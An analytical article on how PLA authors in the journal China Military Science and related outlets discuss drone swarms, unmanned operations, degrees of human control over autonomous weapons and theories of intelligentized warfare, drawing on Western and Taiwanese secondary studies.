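# Autonomy, unmanned systems and drone swarms in the journal China Military Science

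## The journal and the theory of war its authors start from

*China Military Science* (中国军事科学) is a Chinese-language journal of military theory in which officers and scholars of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, discuss what future wars will look like and how China should prepare for them. Since 2018 some of its contributors have written about unmanned systems, meaning aircraft, vehicles and vessels with no crew aboard, and about swarms, which are groups of these machines that coordinate with one another. They ask what these weapons are good for, how crewed and uncrewed platforms should share a mission (manned-unmanned teaming), and which decisions a person must make. They base their answers on older PLA theory about how technology changes war.

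### Who runs the journal and who writes in it

The China Society of Military Science and the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences sponsor the journal, according to Oriprobe's catalogue entry for *China Military Science*. The Academy is the more important sponsor. Its short official profile, *军事科学院简介* (2021), describes it as the highest military research institution in the armed forces and a think tank to the Communist Party's central leadership and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Its researchers cover more than sixty disciplines, so strategists work in the same institution as specialists in information systems, weapons technology and military medicine.

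The journal's readers are mostly PLA officers. Thomas (2020), in *The Chinese Way of War*, a study for the US Army, went through more than 400 titles from issues since 1999 and likened the journal to *Joint Force Quarterly* and *Parameters*, two professional journals of the American military. Much of what Thomas found was history and ideology, including articles on Sun Tzu, Marx and Mao. But the subjects also change with the leadership's view of the next war. Under Jiang Zemin, who wanted the PLA ready for "local wars under high-tech conditions", the journal ran 21 articles on high-tech local war between 1999 and 2003, and only one on People's War, Mao's doctrine of mass mobilisation. Counting titles is a crude method, but the gap is wide, and it suggests that one should expect a run of articles on drones after a leader has called for intelligent weapons.

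Contributors range from academics to top leaders, including Chang Wanquan, who published an article there in 2014 while he was defence minister. The journal also publishes some criticism. In 2002 the PLA strategist Li Bingyan complained that China's tradition of trickery and its neglect of science had held back military thought. A year later, a writer in the journal took up the argument and urged the PLA to rely more on stratagem and technology than on numbers. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, calls *China Military Science* and its sister journal *Military Art* "arguably the most authoritative" of the PLA's academic periodicals.

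### Where a journal article ranks

Although China Military Science is the most authoritative periodical, its articles carry much less authority than the PLA's main texts. The documents that bind units rank highest, and outsiders rarely see them. In November 2020, for example, the Central Military Commission issued trial guidelines on joint operations, and the stated reasons included the rapid development of intelligent, stealthy and unmanned weapons. Morris notes that the full text has never been published.

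China's defence white papers, the latest from July 2019, set out the government's public position in general terms. For more detail, foreign analysts turn to the *Science of Military Strategy*, a book on war, deterrence and the building of forces that PLA officers also study as a textbook. The Academy of Military Sciences and the PLA's National Defense University have produced six editions over four decades. Thirty-five scholars under Major General Shou Xiaosong wrote the Academy's 2013 edition, which Morris considers the most authoritative one available. The university's edition followed in 2020. CSIS, a Washington think tank that has translated a chapter of the university's textbook, describes it as an authoritative study reference for senior officers.

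Even the *Science of Military Strategy* is not official policy, but it has an advantage over a journal article because of how the PLA produces it. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* notes that individual officers often speak only for themselves, whereas dozens of senior authors work for years on an Academy edition to produce a "heavily vetted consensus document". Such a document is a reliable guide to what the institution accepts, but it is slow to produce and tends to leave out whatever its authors could not agree on.

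Scholars disagree about how much the 2020 edition changed. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads it as a decisive doctrinal turn towards war based on artificial intelligence (AI). Morris thinks it mostly repeats earlier thinking, with new sections on China's security environment and new technologies. Morris's reading seems safer because he compares the book with its predecessors, whereas Mayer's short essay treats a university textbook as proof of what the whole PLA has adopted. Morris also reports that PLA participants at an unofficial dialogue told him no further edition was forthcoming from either institution.

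In an April 2025 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre at the US Air Force's Air University, John Chen and Emilie Stewart found that the consensus strategy texts praise unmanned warfare but do not discuss the autonomy it would need. Discussion of how far a machine should choose its own route or target, and what a commander does while it chooses, appears instead in the journals, where authors write under their own names and can speculate without committing the Academy. This is the main reason to read the journals, although they rank below the strategy texts.

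### Forms of war

PLA writers usually explain drones through a theory of history. Its central term is the form of war (战争形态), the kind of warfare that an era's main technology produces. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, traces the idea through several PLA authors. Li Minghai of the National Defense University gives the most openly Marxist version, in which the way people produce goods determines the way they fight. In this account, handcraft went with spears and swords, industry brought mechanized war with tanks, aircraft and ships, and the information industry brought informationized war, in which the side with better information wins. Li expects intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) to follow when AI takes over calculation from the human brain and becomes the leading method of production.

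The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* described a similar sequence but based it on three elements of war: materials, energy and information. Mechanized armies used materials and energy to destroy people and equipment. In informationized war, information matters most, and an attacker may paralyse the enemy's chain of command by non-physical means such as cyberattack.

The third stage became official language between the government's white papers of 2015 and 2019. In 2015 the government wrote only that the form of war was moving faster towards informationization. In 2019 it added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". The wording is cautious, and the government still described war in the 2019 paper as evolving towards the informationized form.

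PLA authors disagree about how much the new form of warfare differs from the old. Li Shijiang and two colleagues, who define it as a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods", expect a break like the one gunpowder caused when it made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College see it as the highest stage of informationized war, growing out of digital and networked warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a middle position, arguing that the new form continues the old one because AI is a kind of information technology, but that it could still prove as revolutionary as mechanization, depending on how well AI develops. Iida regards Li Dapeng's view as the closest to common ground. The disagreement affects what an army should buy, because unmanned forces might replace much of what the PLA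 has spent decades acquiring if the break is real, but would add to it if the change is gradual.

The term "intelligent warfare" still had no settled meaning in the years after it became prominent. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed 52 articles that Chinese official and military outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the writers did not define intelligent warfare but described it as a more advanced stage of war in which AI enters every military activity and human and machine intelligence combine. They agreed that it depends on data, algorithms and computing power. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of its basic attributes. They also distinguish it from the broader term military intelligentization (军事智能化), which covers any military use of AI, in or out of combat.

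### War between operational systems

PLA theorists also expect each side to fight as an operational system (体系), the linked whole of its sensors, weapons, networks and command. In this view, a battle is more an attempt to break the links that make the enemy's aircraft useful than a contest between the two sides' aircraft. An air-defence battery with an undamaged, fully loaded launcher, for example, cannot do its job if it loses the radar that finds the target or the data link that passes on the target's position. An attacker who understands the links can therefore defeat a stronger force without destroying most of it.

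The idea long predates the current interest in AI and has outlasted several changes of fashion. Thomas, writing in 2020, noticed a slight shift from attacking systems of systems towards attacking the enemy's algorithms, but expected what he calls "system sabotage" to keep its importance. As late as 2026 three PLA Air Force authors, Zhang, Sun and Hu (2026), in *Research on Integrated Defense Against Precision Strikes by the Powerful Enemy*, still built their proposals on confrontation between systems. ("Powerful enemy" is a standard PLA phrase for the United States.)

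In this theory, a drone's value lies in what it adds to the whole operational system. It can serve as a sensor, relay, decoy or weapon, and a commander can accept losing it. Li Minghai imagines a system of widely scattered units joined by a "cloud brain" that gathers information, supports command and quickly rebuilds its network after a cyberattack, so that the system can survive the kind of attack recommended in the theory.

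### From forecast to instruction

Chinese engineers took up swarms well before the theorists did. Their technical papers on swarms date from about 2003 and often followed American work. The strategists' best-known statement came ten years later, when the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* forecast war that would be "unmanned, silent, and intangible". The Chinese phrase (无人、无形、无声) literally means "without people, without form, without sound". Elsa Kania, in the Jamestown Foundation's *Swarms at War* (2017), translates it as "unmanned, invisible, and silent" and connects it with growing intelligentization. By then PLA strategists already expected swarms to overwhelm the defences of valuable targets through saturation attack, which means sending more attackers than the defender can engage at once.

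In his report to the Communist Party's 19th Congress on 18 October 2017, Xi Jinping, head of the Party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Party congresses meet once every five years and their reports set priorities for the whole state, so the PLA was obliged to act on this call in a way it was not obliged to act on a forecast in a strategy text. Pollpeter and Kerrigan therefore start their survey from that date. After it, a PLA theorist could treat the arrival of intelligentized war as given and argue about the details.

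PLA theorists try to shape future wars as well as predict them. Thomas notes their interest in "designing future battlefields" in peacetime, by which they mean deciding what kind of war would suit China and building towards it. In this tradition, an article about a weapon that does not yet exist is partly a proposal about what to build. Thomas also notes growing attention to swarm operations, with robots on land, in the air and at sea modelled on wolves, wasps and fish respectively.

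### Five articles, read at second hand

Five articles in *China Military Science* carry most of what outsiders know about this discussion:

- Li Jiafu, 2018, no. 6
- Zhang Yuantao and co-authors, 2019, no. 3
- Chen Yugong, 2020, no. 4
- Hua Ji, 2023, no. 1
- Wang Jun, 2023, no. 2

The first two papers together cover kinds of drone operation and degrees of human control. Chen Yugong examines what would make swarms work, and the two 2023 papers discuss theories of how a force wins with such weapons.

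Outsiders know these articles chiefly through Chen and Stewart's English summaries. Because the summaries paraphrase, a phrase that sounds like a PLA slogan may be Chen and Stewart's own, and a qualification in the Chinese may be missing. Chen and Stewart also chose which articles to discuss, and the five they chose are too few to represent the journal, let alone the PLA. Thomas counted 32 articles in the journal on civil-military integration alone between 2013 and 2018.

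Checking the original articles has become harder. The main online route to Chinese journals is CNKI, a commercial database of academic publications, and in March 2023 foreign subscribers learned of cuts to their access. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American research based on such databases had alarmed Beijing and helped prompt the restrictions. By April 2024 foreign users could again reach theses, conference proceedings, standards and statistical yearbooks, according to an update to *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023) by East View, which sells CNKI subscriptions. But *China Military Science* itself, Morris writes, appears to be no longer publicly available, and since February 2025 new rules have restricted what anyone in China may post online about military matters.

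Some PLA writing still reaches foreign readers, but which pieces do now depends a good deal on luck and on what a few translators select. In August 2026 the US Naval War College published its translation of the article by Zhang and colleagues, from an Air Force research journal. A month earlier it had translated a piece from an internal PLA journal in which Yue Zhiqiang and two co-authors urged faster development of unmanned aircraft, surface vessels and submarines.

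Analysts disagree about whether open PLA texts are honest. Thomas warns foreign readers against deception, citing the old stratagem of appearing weak when strong, and calls the 2019 white paper's account of the PLA's progress in mechanization a fabrication. Gregory Kulacki, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Military Strategy* (2017), reports that people who wrote the *Science of Military Strategy* told him they had not considered its effect on foreign readers at all and were writing for China's own defence establishment and its leaders. Both men may be right about the texts they had in mind, since a white paper is written for the world and a professional journal for colleagues. Beijing's decision to restrict access to CNKI is also some evidence against the idea that the journals are meant to deceive foreigners, although the database holds a great deal besides military theory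 and the restriction may have been aimed at other material.

If we take it as sincere, a signed article is good evidence of which ideas are circulating among people the Academy's editors think worth printing, and which problems those people consider unsolved. It is poor evidence that the Central Military Commission has adopted an idea. Pollpeter and Kerrigan similarly note that the articles in their survey may not represent official policy but may reveal what the wider military community is considering. An article is almost no evidence of whether any unit has the equipment or training to carry out an idea, which has to be judged from tests, parades, exercises and purchases.

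## 2018 and 2019: kinds of drone operation and degrees of human control

In the 2018 article, Li Jiafu argues that today's drones are not truly unmanned because, although they carry no crew, people elsewhere still fly them, watch their cameras and decide when they fire. (The account here of Li's article and the 2019 article on swarms comes from Chen and Stewart's English summaries.) The Chinese engineers Lü Jinhu, Ran Maopeng, Wang Chengcai and colleagues (2024) similarly wrote in *Intelligent Cooperation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft* that drones still relied mainly on operators at ground stations for control, and that some aircraft needed two or more operators each. Flying drones this way keeps pilots out of danger but does not reduce the number an air force needs.

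Li wants a force centred on unmanned systems, with people in support. He Lei described something similar in the PLA's newspaper in August 2019, according to *A Study of the Development of Mainland China's Drone "Swarm Operations"* (Chen Chin-ping and Hsu Ming-ching, 2021), a review of mainland writing by two Taiwanese officers. In He Lei's version, commanders and staff stay out of sight in the rear, and machines fill every front-line post they can.

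### Four forms of unmanned operation

Li divides unmanned operations into four forms. One is the human-machine team, best known in its "loyal wingman" version, in which a crewed aircraft leads and several drones follow its orders. In a 2019 Chinese description that Chen Chin-ping and Hsu reproduce, the human leader controls every platform, sensor and weapon, and the drone is only a "sensor" and "shooter" sent ahead. Lü and colleagues point out that a pilot trying to slip through enemy defences must keep silent to avoid early detection by radar, so it helps to have a drone in front to take the risk of searching.

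Li's "lone eagle" is a single drone that people fly from the rear. China's Wing Loong drones, which can find a target and then attack it, fit this description. They are vulnerable because they are large, valuable and alone. Luo Hailong, Wu Jian and Wang Xin (2019), of PLA Unit 66133, argue in *Some Thoughts on Drone Swarm Warfare* that better early warning and air defence have made it harder for big, expensive drones to enter defended airspace, fight and survive. Chen Chin-ping and Hsu relay a similar judgement about the Wing Loong-2, saying that China was in no hurry to buy it because it was vulnerable to modern fighters and surface-to-air missiles.

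Autonomous swarms use many drones instead of a single aircraft. Each drone follows simple rules of movement and watches its neighbours, and the group behaves in an orderly way without a central controller. The last of Li's forms, operations integrated across the whole operational system, extends the cooperation beyond the drones. For example, a drone might take a target's position from a ship's radar and pass a more accurate position to a missile battery on land.

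The forms overlap a good deal. Some PLA writers of the period expected a crewed aircraft to command a swarm, which would make the group both a human-machine team and a swarm. Either form could also be part of an integrated operation. Li's list is more useful as a range of ways to divide work between people and machines. When Li wrote, the lone eagle was the usual way to use a large armed drone. Swarms were still mostly a prospect, and in April 2020 the PLA's newspaper described them as an important form of future combat.

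Many Chinese writers see human-machine teams as a remedy for weak autonomy. *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025), a study by the American research organisation CNA, describes Chinese authors who doubt that their country's drones can respond well to unfamiliar surroundings or unexpected attacks. These authors would pair the drones with crewed fighters to combine the experience, intuition and initiative of people with machines that are cheap, feel no fear and can be sent close to the target. This aim is more modest than Li's, since the person in the fighter stays at the centre of the force.

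### Who decides what

Li also distinguishes three degrees of human control. The usual terms refer to a "loop", the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Chen Chin-ping and Hsu found the same scheme in other mainland writing and give its definitions:

- **In the loop:** a person decides and controls everything the drone does.
- **On the loop:** the drone decides and acts under its instructions, and a person can take over at any time.
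- **Outside the loop:** a person gives the drone a target and limits on its actions, and it decides the rest.

They attribute the definitions jointly to several mainland sources, the earliest from 2013, so Li was probably using shared terms rather than proposing new ones.

In 2016, Chinese media carried an animation of a swarm hunting for an enemy missile launcher and then dive-bombing it, according to Kania's article for the Jamestown Foundation. If a single drone flew this mission, the decisions would be divided between the human operator and the drone roughly as follows under each degree of control.

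| Decision | In the loop | On the loop | Outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to look for, and where | Person | Person | Person, who also sets limits |
| Which route to fly | Person | Drone | Drone |
| Whether the object is a launcher | Person | Drone, but a person can overrule it | Drone |
| Whether to fire | Person | Drone, unless a person takes over | Drone, within the limits |
| Whether to attack again | Person | Drone, unless a person takes over | Drone, within the limits |

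The degrees of control differ most at the decision to fire. When the operator is in the loop, the drone attacks only if ordered to. When the operator is on the loop, the drone attacks unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is distracted, confused or too slow has in effect approved the attack. When the operator is outside the loop, they have no influence after giving the instructions. If those instructions allow the drone to attack any launcher in a valley and the enemy has parked a decoy there, the drone may attack the decoy without anyone being able to notice.

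Li's idea of command by intervention belongs mainly to the middle case. The commander sets the task, lets the machines carry it out and steps in only when something needs correcting. The approach is attractive mainly because it suits large groups. If every aircraft needed two operators, as some drones do, a group of 119 would need 238 people, who would have to coordinate fast enough to keep the aircraft from colliding. A commander who intervenes only occasionally could in principle supervise the whole group.

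The method works only if the commander can see what the drones are doing, understand it in time and change it over a working link. Jamming could cut that link during an attack. A drone that carried on would then be outside the loop, even if its designers had not intended this, while one that turned back could easily be defeated by jamming. Someone has to choose between these responses before the mission starts, and that choice is a better indication of the real degree of human control than the method's label. PLA writers took up the wider debate about human control in the following two years.

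### Goose flock, bee swarm and mothership

In 2019, Zhang Yuantao, Li and Wang described three kinds of swarm warfare. In a "goose flock", drones of different types carry out successive tasks. One drone might find the missile launcher, another jam the radar that protects it, a third attack and a fourth check the damage. A "bee swarm" relies on saturation attack. In the "mothership" kind, a larger platform carries small drones towards the target and releases them.

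These kinds of warfare place different demands on the drones. A goose flock can work with modest autonomy, because the tasks come one after another and a person may have time to approve each step. But it depends heavily on communications, since the attacking drone needs the position that the scout has found. Saving money by buying fewer drones is also risky, because they are specialised. If the flock has only one jammer, losing it may stop all the tasks that follow. Buying spares would solve this problem but make the flock larger and more expensive.

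A bee swarm needs more autonomy in flight, because no staff could steer so many aircraft by hand through a defended area. The drones must share their positions with their neighbours, but do not need a constant link to headquarters if they already have their task. They must also be cheap, because the commander expects to lose many of them.

A mothership lets small drones reach a distant target without carrying fuel for the whole journey, and it may also direct them. In one scheme that Chen Chin-ping and Hsu summarise, a drone scouts ahead, sends its findings back to a mother aircraft, attacks when ordered and reports the result so that a further strike can follow. Each drone needs less intelligence, but the communications and much of the cost are concentrated in one aircraft. PLA writers on defence against swarms had also noticed this concentration, and advised finding the carrier early and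 destroying it before it could release its drones.

A mothership is a means of delivery, and it could release a bee swarm. Luo and colleagues describe another means: multi-tube launchers, mounted on various platforms, that fire drones in quick succession until a sizeable group is in the air. Chen Chin-ping and Hsu found that Chinese authors used several names for much the same idea and had no agreed definition.

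### The advantages claimed for swarms

Chinese writers of these years claimed that swarms would win through numbers, small size, low cost and the ability to keep working under jamming. Much of their evidence came from the United States. Kania observed in 2017 that even the large Chinese demonstrations seemed to deliberately follow American ones, with more aircraft.

*When Drones Have Swarm Intelligence*, by Zhang Yan and Wang Le, gives the best figure for the advantage of attacking with many drones at once. It reports that in 2016 the US Navy ran hundreds of simulated drone attacks on Aegis, the air-defence system of its cruisers and destroyers. When eight drones attacked together, the system could not distribute its fire well, and an average of about 2.8 got through. But this was only a simulation, and Zhang Yan and Wang call the drones a "pseudo-swarm" because people controlled each one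 separately and the drones exchanged no information.

The result therefore supports saturation but not autonomy. It also counts somewhat against Yang Feilong and Li Shijiang's claim, in the PLA's newspaper in March 2020, that adding more drones changes combat effect little unless the drones have shared awareness. Eight drones without shared awareness already gave the simulated ship serious trouble. Coordination might have helped more of them get through, but the simulation cannot show how many.

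Chinese flights had shown that many small aircraft could fly together. In November 2016 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), working with Tsinghua University and a technology company, presented a formation of 67 small fixed-wing drones that controlled themselves over a network without a central node. CETC flew 119 in June 2017. Fixed-wing drones are harder to fly in formation than the quadcopters of a light show because they cannot hover while they locate their neighbours. These were, however, company demonstrations rather than trials by PLA units. Chen Chin-ping and Hsu include saturation strike among the tasks completed in 2016, but the attack in Kania's account is the computer-generated one on the missile launcher, and it would be unwise to count it as a weapons test.

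PLA writers who praised small drones for flying low and being hard to detect also admitted that they carry weak weapons, move slowly and stay up only briefly, which limits their range. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare*, treat long range as a requirement and recommend drones with a take-off weight of more than 150 kilograms. These would have folding wings and launch one after another from a container, although the launching equipment still needed work, including a way to connect the engine to the propeller once the drone was outside. Such drones are much larger than the miniature aircraft in many descriptions of swarms. They need no mothership to bring them close to the target, but they are easier to see and presumably more expensive.

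The cost argument is that a drone costs far less than the missile that shoots it down, so the defender spends more than the attacker even when the defence works. This seems right for simple drones and expensive missiles. But the attacker also has to count the drones that fail. At the rate in the Aegis simulation, the attacker had to send nearly three drones for each one that got through, not counting any mothership or launcher. The defender can also choose cheaper weapons, such as the guns, lasers and other drones that PLA writers themselves proposed. The evidence on price is again partly American, since Zhang and Dong support their case by analysing the costs of several low-cost US drones. Chinese authors also wanted each drone to be as cheap as possible but clever enough to cooperate with the rest, and these aims conflict.

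Resistance to jamming is the weakest of the claims. The argument is that a swarm has no centre, so when an enemy jams or destroys some drones, the others can rearrange themselves and continue. This is plausible when the losses are scattered, but jamming can affect every drone in an area at once, and then there may be no healthy neighbours to take over. The mainland articles that Chen Chin-ping and Hsu reviewed describe the drones' wireless links as open, weak and easy to jam, and their electronics as poorly protected because the makers want the drones to be small and cheap. Some of these articles are sources for both the claimed resistance to jamming and the vulnerability to it. An enemy might also send false commands through the network and capture the swarm or make it destroy itself.

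Official research plans support the less favourable view. Kania found that in August 2016 the Central Military Commission's equipment department listed protection against jamming for "bee swarm" networks among the research it wanted to fund. The PLA evidently regarded jamming as an engineering problem. A drone that can finish its task without any link would resist jamming better, but it would also operate further outside the loop, where command by intervention no longer works.

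### What the PLA lacked

Chen and Stewart also report complaints from 2018 that the PLA lacked the regulations, research and training it needed for drones. Research was still a concern in July 2019, when Luo and colleagues, writing from a numbered PLA unit, said that the PLA "urgently needs" to study the tactics, technology and operational use of swarms. They described swarms as an important direction for equipment development and said that other major powers were already exploring them through theory and tactical trials.

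The gaps in regulations and training are at least as serious for what Li had in mind. An officer who commands by intervention needs to know when to overrule a drone, who has the authority to do so and what the drone will do if the order does not arrive. Better software does not settle these questions, so the PLA would have to write rules and have officers practise applying them, preferably in exercises where the link sometimes fails.

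## 2020 and 2021: making swarms work, and who decides

In the 2020 article, Chen Yugong asks what it would take to make swarms work. Outsiders again depend on Chen and Stewart's English summary. According to the summary, Chen Yugong compares what people and machines each do better, describes three ways to divide reconnaissance, electronic warfare, strike and command between them, and considers which drones a force should be able to recover.

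### Dividing the work

In the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed, PLA writers of the time largely agreed that machines are precise and calculate quickly, while people are creative and adapt to surprises. Some concluded that machines would be better at the science of war and people at the art of war. One of them, Li Xu, added that people are better at finding the weak points of intelligent weapons.

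The results of such a comparison differ by job. In reconnaissance, a machine is well suited to watching a large area for hours, but a person may still have to tell a missile launcher from a decoy. Speed matters more in electronic warfare, because a radar can change frequency faster than an operator can react. In a strike, a machine can easily fly to a known point, but it is hard for it to judge whether the object there is worth destroying. Most PLA writers wanted to keep command for people, at least at the highest level.

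Whether to recover a drone depends mostly on its price and its chance of survival. Suppose a drone costs $100,000. If the enemy shoots down one in ten on each sortie, a drone will fly ten sorties on average, at $10,000 each. If the enemy shoots down half, it will fly only two, at $50,000 each. Recovery also requires fuel for the return journey, a way to land and a crew to prepare the drone for its next flight. Recovery therefore makes most sense for drones that carry expensive sensors or jammers and can stay some distance from the enemy. It makes little sense for cheap attack drones, and none for those that explode on the target.

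### The objections of 2020

Chen and Stewart record four objections to swarms raised in 2020. Two are that large drones cost too much to use in swarms and that small ones are slow and carry little. Making the large drones recoverable would help only if enough of them survived. The PLA has nevertheless remained interested in using large numbers of drones. A March 2026 article in its newspaper discussed "winning by quantity" in swarm operations, and McCauley, in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, expects that opponents will have to spend more on cheap defences.

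Chen Yugong also worried that one commander might lose control of many systems, which is a problem even when every link works. If each of 200 drones needs one decision from its commander every ten minutes, the commander must make one every three seconds. In *Commanding the Swarm*, the American defence analyst Scharre (2015) suggests splitting the work among several people, so that one monitors the condition of the aircraft, another sets the goals and a third approves dangerous actions such as the use of force. This would lighten the load but give up some of the staff savings that make swarms attractive. Chinese state television later showed one soldier controlling 200 drones, according to 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm*, but we cannot tell from the number of operators how many decisions that soldier had to make.

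The remaining objection is that orders must become machine-readable. An officer who receives the order "keep the enemy's air defences quiet until the infantry is across the river" can fill in what the commander left out. A drone needs the boundaries of the area, the types of target it may attack, a start and end time, and a way to recognise that the infantry has crossed. It also needs to know which requirements to drop if it cannot meet them all. Scharre describes simpler orders for a whole swarm, such as disperse, encircle or evade, which are easier to send but leave more for the drones to decide. He also describes a method in which the controller marks targets as attractive and threats as repellent and lets the drones respond.

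### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Scharre distinguishes four ways of coordinating a swarm. Chen and Stewart applied this scheme to PLA patents, and it is not the journal's own.

Under central control, every drone reports to one planner, which assigns each drone its task. Under hierarchical control, each leader directs a small group of drones and answers to a higher controller. In coordination by consensus, the drones divide the tasks among themselves by voting or by an auction, in which, for example, the drone that can reach a target most easily gets the task. In emergent coordination, the drones do not negotiate but only watch and react to one another, as in Li Jiafu's autonomous swarms.

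The number of communication links that each method needs for 40 drones shows much of the trade-off. The figures below, which are not from Scharre, leave out any separate link to a human commander.

| Method | Arrangement | Links in total | Links at the busiest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Every drone linked to one planner | 40 | 40 |
| Hierarchical | Five groups of eight, each with a leader | 40 | 8 |
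| Consensus, everyone with everyone | Every pair of drones linked | 780 | 39 |
| Consensus, neighbours only | Each drone linked to four others | 80 | 4 |
| Emergent | Drones watch one another | 0 | 0 |

Linking every pair in a swarm of 40 drones takes 780 links, because each drone connects to 39 others and each link joins two drones. With 80 drones, it takes 3,160 links, while central control needs 80. Designers can avoid this growth by having drones communicate only with their neighbours, but information then takes several steps to cross the swarm, and the drones take longer to agree.

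The amount of data a swarm sends depends on more than its number of links. Scharre expects central and hierarchical control to need more bandwidth, because a central planner needs detailed reports from every drone and has to send detailed instructions back. Drones that vote or bid can use short messages. But a central planner may reach a good plan sooner than a swarm that has to try several solutions.

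The methods also fail differently. An enemy can disable a centrally planned swarm by destroying the planner or cutting its links. In the hierarchical arrangement, losing one leader affects eight drones unless another can take over. A swarm without a centre has no single point of failure, and drones that coordinate only by watching one another do not need radio to do so, although smoke or darkness might blind their cameras. But a commander cannot easily predict what a swarm without a centre will do, which worsens the problem of control that worried Chen Yugong.

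PLA writers knew of these differences, though they did not use Scharre's scheme. In their 2021 article in the PLA's newspaper, Zhang Yan and Wang Le contrast centralised swarms, in which a command centre on the ground controls drones that exchange no information, with distributed swarms, whose members share information directly. They illustrate the weakness of centralised swarms with an attack by 13 fixed-wing drones on a Russian air base in Syria in 2018. Using electronic warfare, gunfire and missiles, the Russians captured six of the drones and shot down the other seven. Zhang and Wang prefer distributed swarms, and cite an American test in which three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small drones.

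Their proposals for distributed swarms draw on animal behaviour, and three of them correspond roughly to Scharre's methods of consensus, hierarchy and emergence. In the first, drones modelled on fish exchange information with their neighbours until they agree on direction and formation. In the second, drones modelled on wolves follow a leader with better sensors, which tracks the target and sets the course. In the third, each drone avoids collisions by moving as though a force pushed it away from anything that came too close. A single swarm could use all three at once. Scharre also recommends mixing methods, and thinks the best swarm would use a central planner while it had enough bandwidth and make its own decisions when it did not.

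A swarm that decides for itself may not suit the PLA as an institution. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, a commentary from a Washington defence think tank, argues that the PLA's plans for AI aim at highly centralised decision-making, which an opponent might be able to exploit. If so, PLA commanders would find self-directing swarms the hardest to trust, even though these swarms best resist jamming.

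### The debate on human control

Pollpeter and Kerrigan produced the best survey of Chinese views on how much to trust machines. They searched for the terms "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" and coded the 52 articles they found by theme. The *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, supplied 69 percent of the articles, and the rest came from *Study Times*, *China Social Science News*, *China National Defense News*, *Science & Technology Daily* and *China Youth Daily*. None came from *China Military Science*. Pollpeter and Kerrigan do cite two articles from the journal, from 2014 and 2017, but these are about cyberspace and were not part of the sample.

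The survey is therefore evidence about the wider debate around the journal. The two partly overlap, since more than a quarter of the surveyed articles had authors from the Academy of Military Sciences, which sponsors the journal. But newspaper articles are short, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that they often pass over technical problems and may not match what the technology can do.

Most of the writers wanted people to stay in command. Human-machine teaming appeared in 34 of the 52 articles. Some writers relied on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people, not weapons, decide wars. Others pointed out that people still have to design and manage the machines, or that the purpose of war is to influence a human enemy. Li Xu argued that the PLA had repeatedly beaten stronger opponents through flexible strategy, which machines could not imitate. Even if machines can't imitate it, they might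 win by other means.

"Human command" covered very different arrangements. Li Xu wanted commanders at every level to make decisions and issue combat orders personally, and called total machine autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race". Dong Wei and Gao Kai, writing in June 2019, wanted people to choose targets, assign missions and define success. The weapons would then scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. Under the definitions current in mainland writing, the person is outside the loop once such a mission begins. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also describe an article that apparently demands human control at every step from observation to action, but their footnote cites a 1998 essay on overseas Chinese, presumably by mistake. The strictest position in the survey therefore has no traceable author.

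A minority of writers expected the speed of AI to remove people from decisions. Chai Shan argued that AI systems would observe, decide and act so quickly that they would replace human commanders. Li Minghai cited the 2016 victory of Google's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol and predicted that machines, which now support human decisions, would one day make the decisions with human support. Some writers expected decisions to take milliseconds or less. If one side's defences do respond that quickly, an opponent that waits for human approval will lose the exchange, so each side has a reason to remove that approval before the other does.

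This argument is strongest for tasks such as shooting down missiles, where seconds matter and there are few options. It is much weaker for deciding whether to start a battle, which a commander may have hours or days to consider. Go is also a poor guide to war, as two of the surveyed writers noted, because both players can see the whole board, while commanders work with incomplete and contradictory information.

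The majority and the minority overlapped. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the same articles by Li Minghai, Chai Shan and He Lei both for the view that machines need people and for the view that machines will take over much of what people do. Li, Chai and He may have been distinguishing between the near and distant future, or between strategy and tactics. They may also have thought it prudent to affirm that people decide wars before describing a war in which people make few of the decisions.

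### Error, responsibility and first strikes

Even enthusiastic writers saw that corrupted data, disguises or a new enemy tactic could make the machines fail. Several writers feared that autonomous weapons could not tell civilians from soldiers and would feel no compassion or regret. Others worried that the weapons' operators might come to treat killing as a video game. Such ethical questions came up in 11 of the 52 articles, a sizeable minority for outlets close to the armed forces and the Party.

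There was no agreement on who is responsible for a mistake. In January 2018 Chen Cong proposed dividing responsibility according to the machine's role. If the system only provides advice, the commander is responsible. If people make the decisions in a human-machine team, they answer for human error. If the system has to act faster than any person could, as in some air defence, its developer is liable. The last rule seems the least workable, because an officer chooses where and when to switch on an air-defence system, and a developer cannot foresee every place where it might operate. Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu warned in 2020 that spreading responsibility over many people could weaken each person's sense of guilt.

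First strikes worried the American analysts more than the Chinese writers. Chong Zhiqiang thought intelligent warfare would strengthen the ability to strike first, which he called an "eternal winning mechanism". Wang Ronghui described autonomous weapons that could hide across a wide area until it was time for a surprise attack. Both writers saw these capabilities as advantages. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion in the sample of how a first strike might escalate a war. Some writers did expect cheap robots to make war more likely by reducing deaths and expense, while others thought the destructive power of AI would lead states to restrain it.

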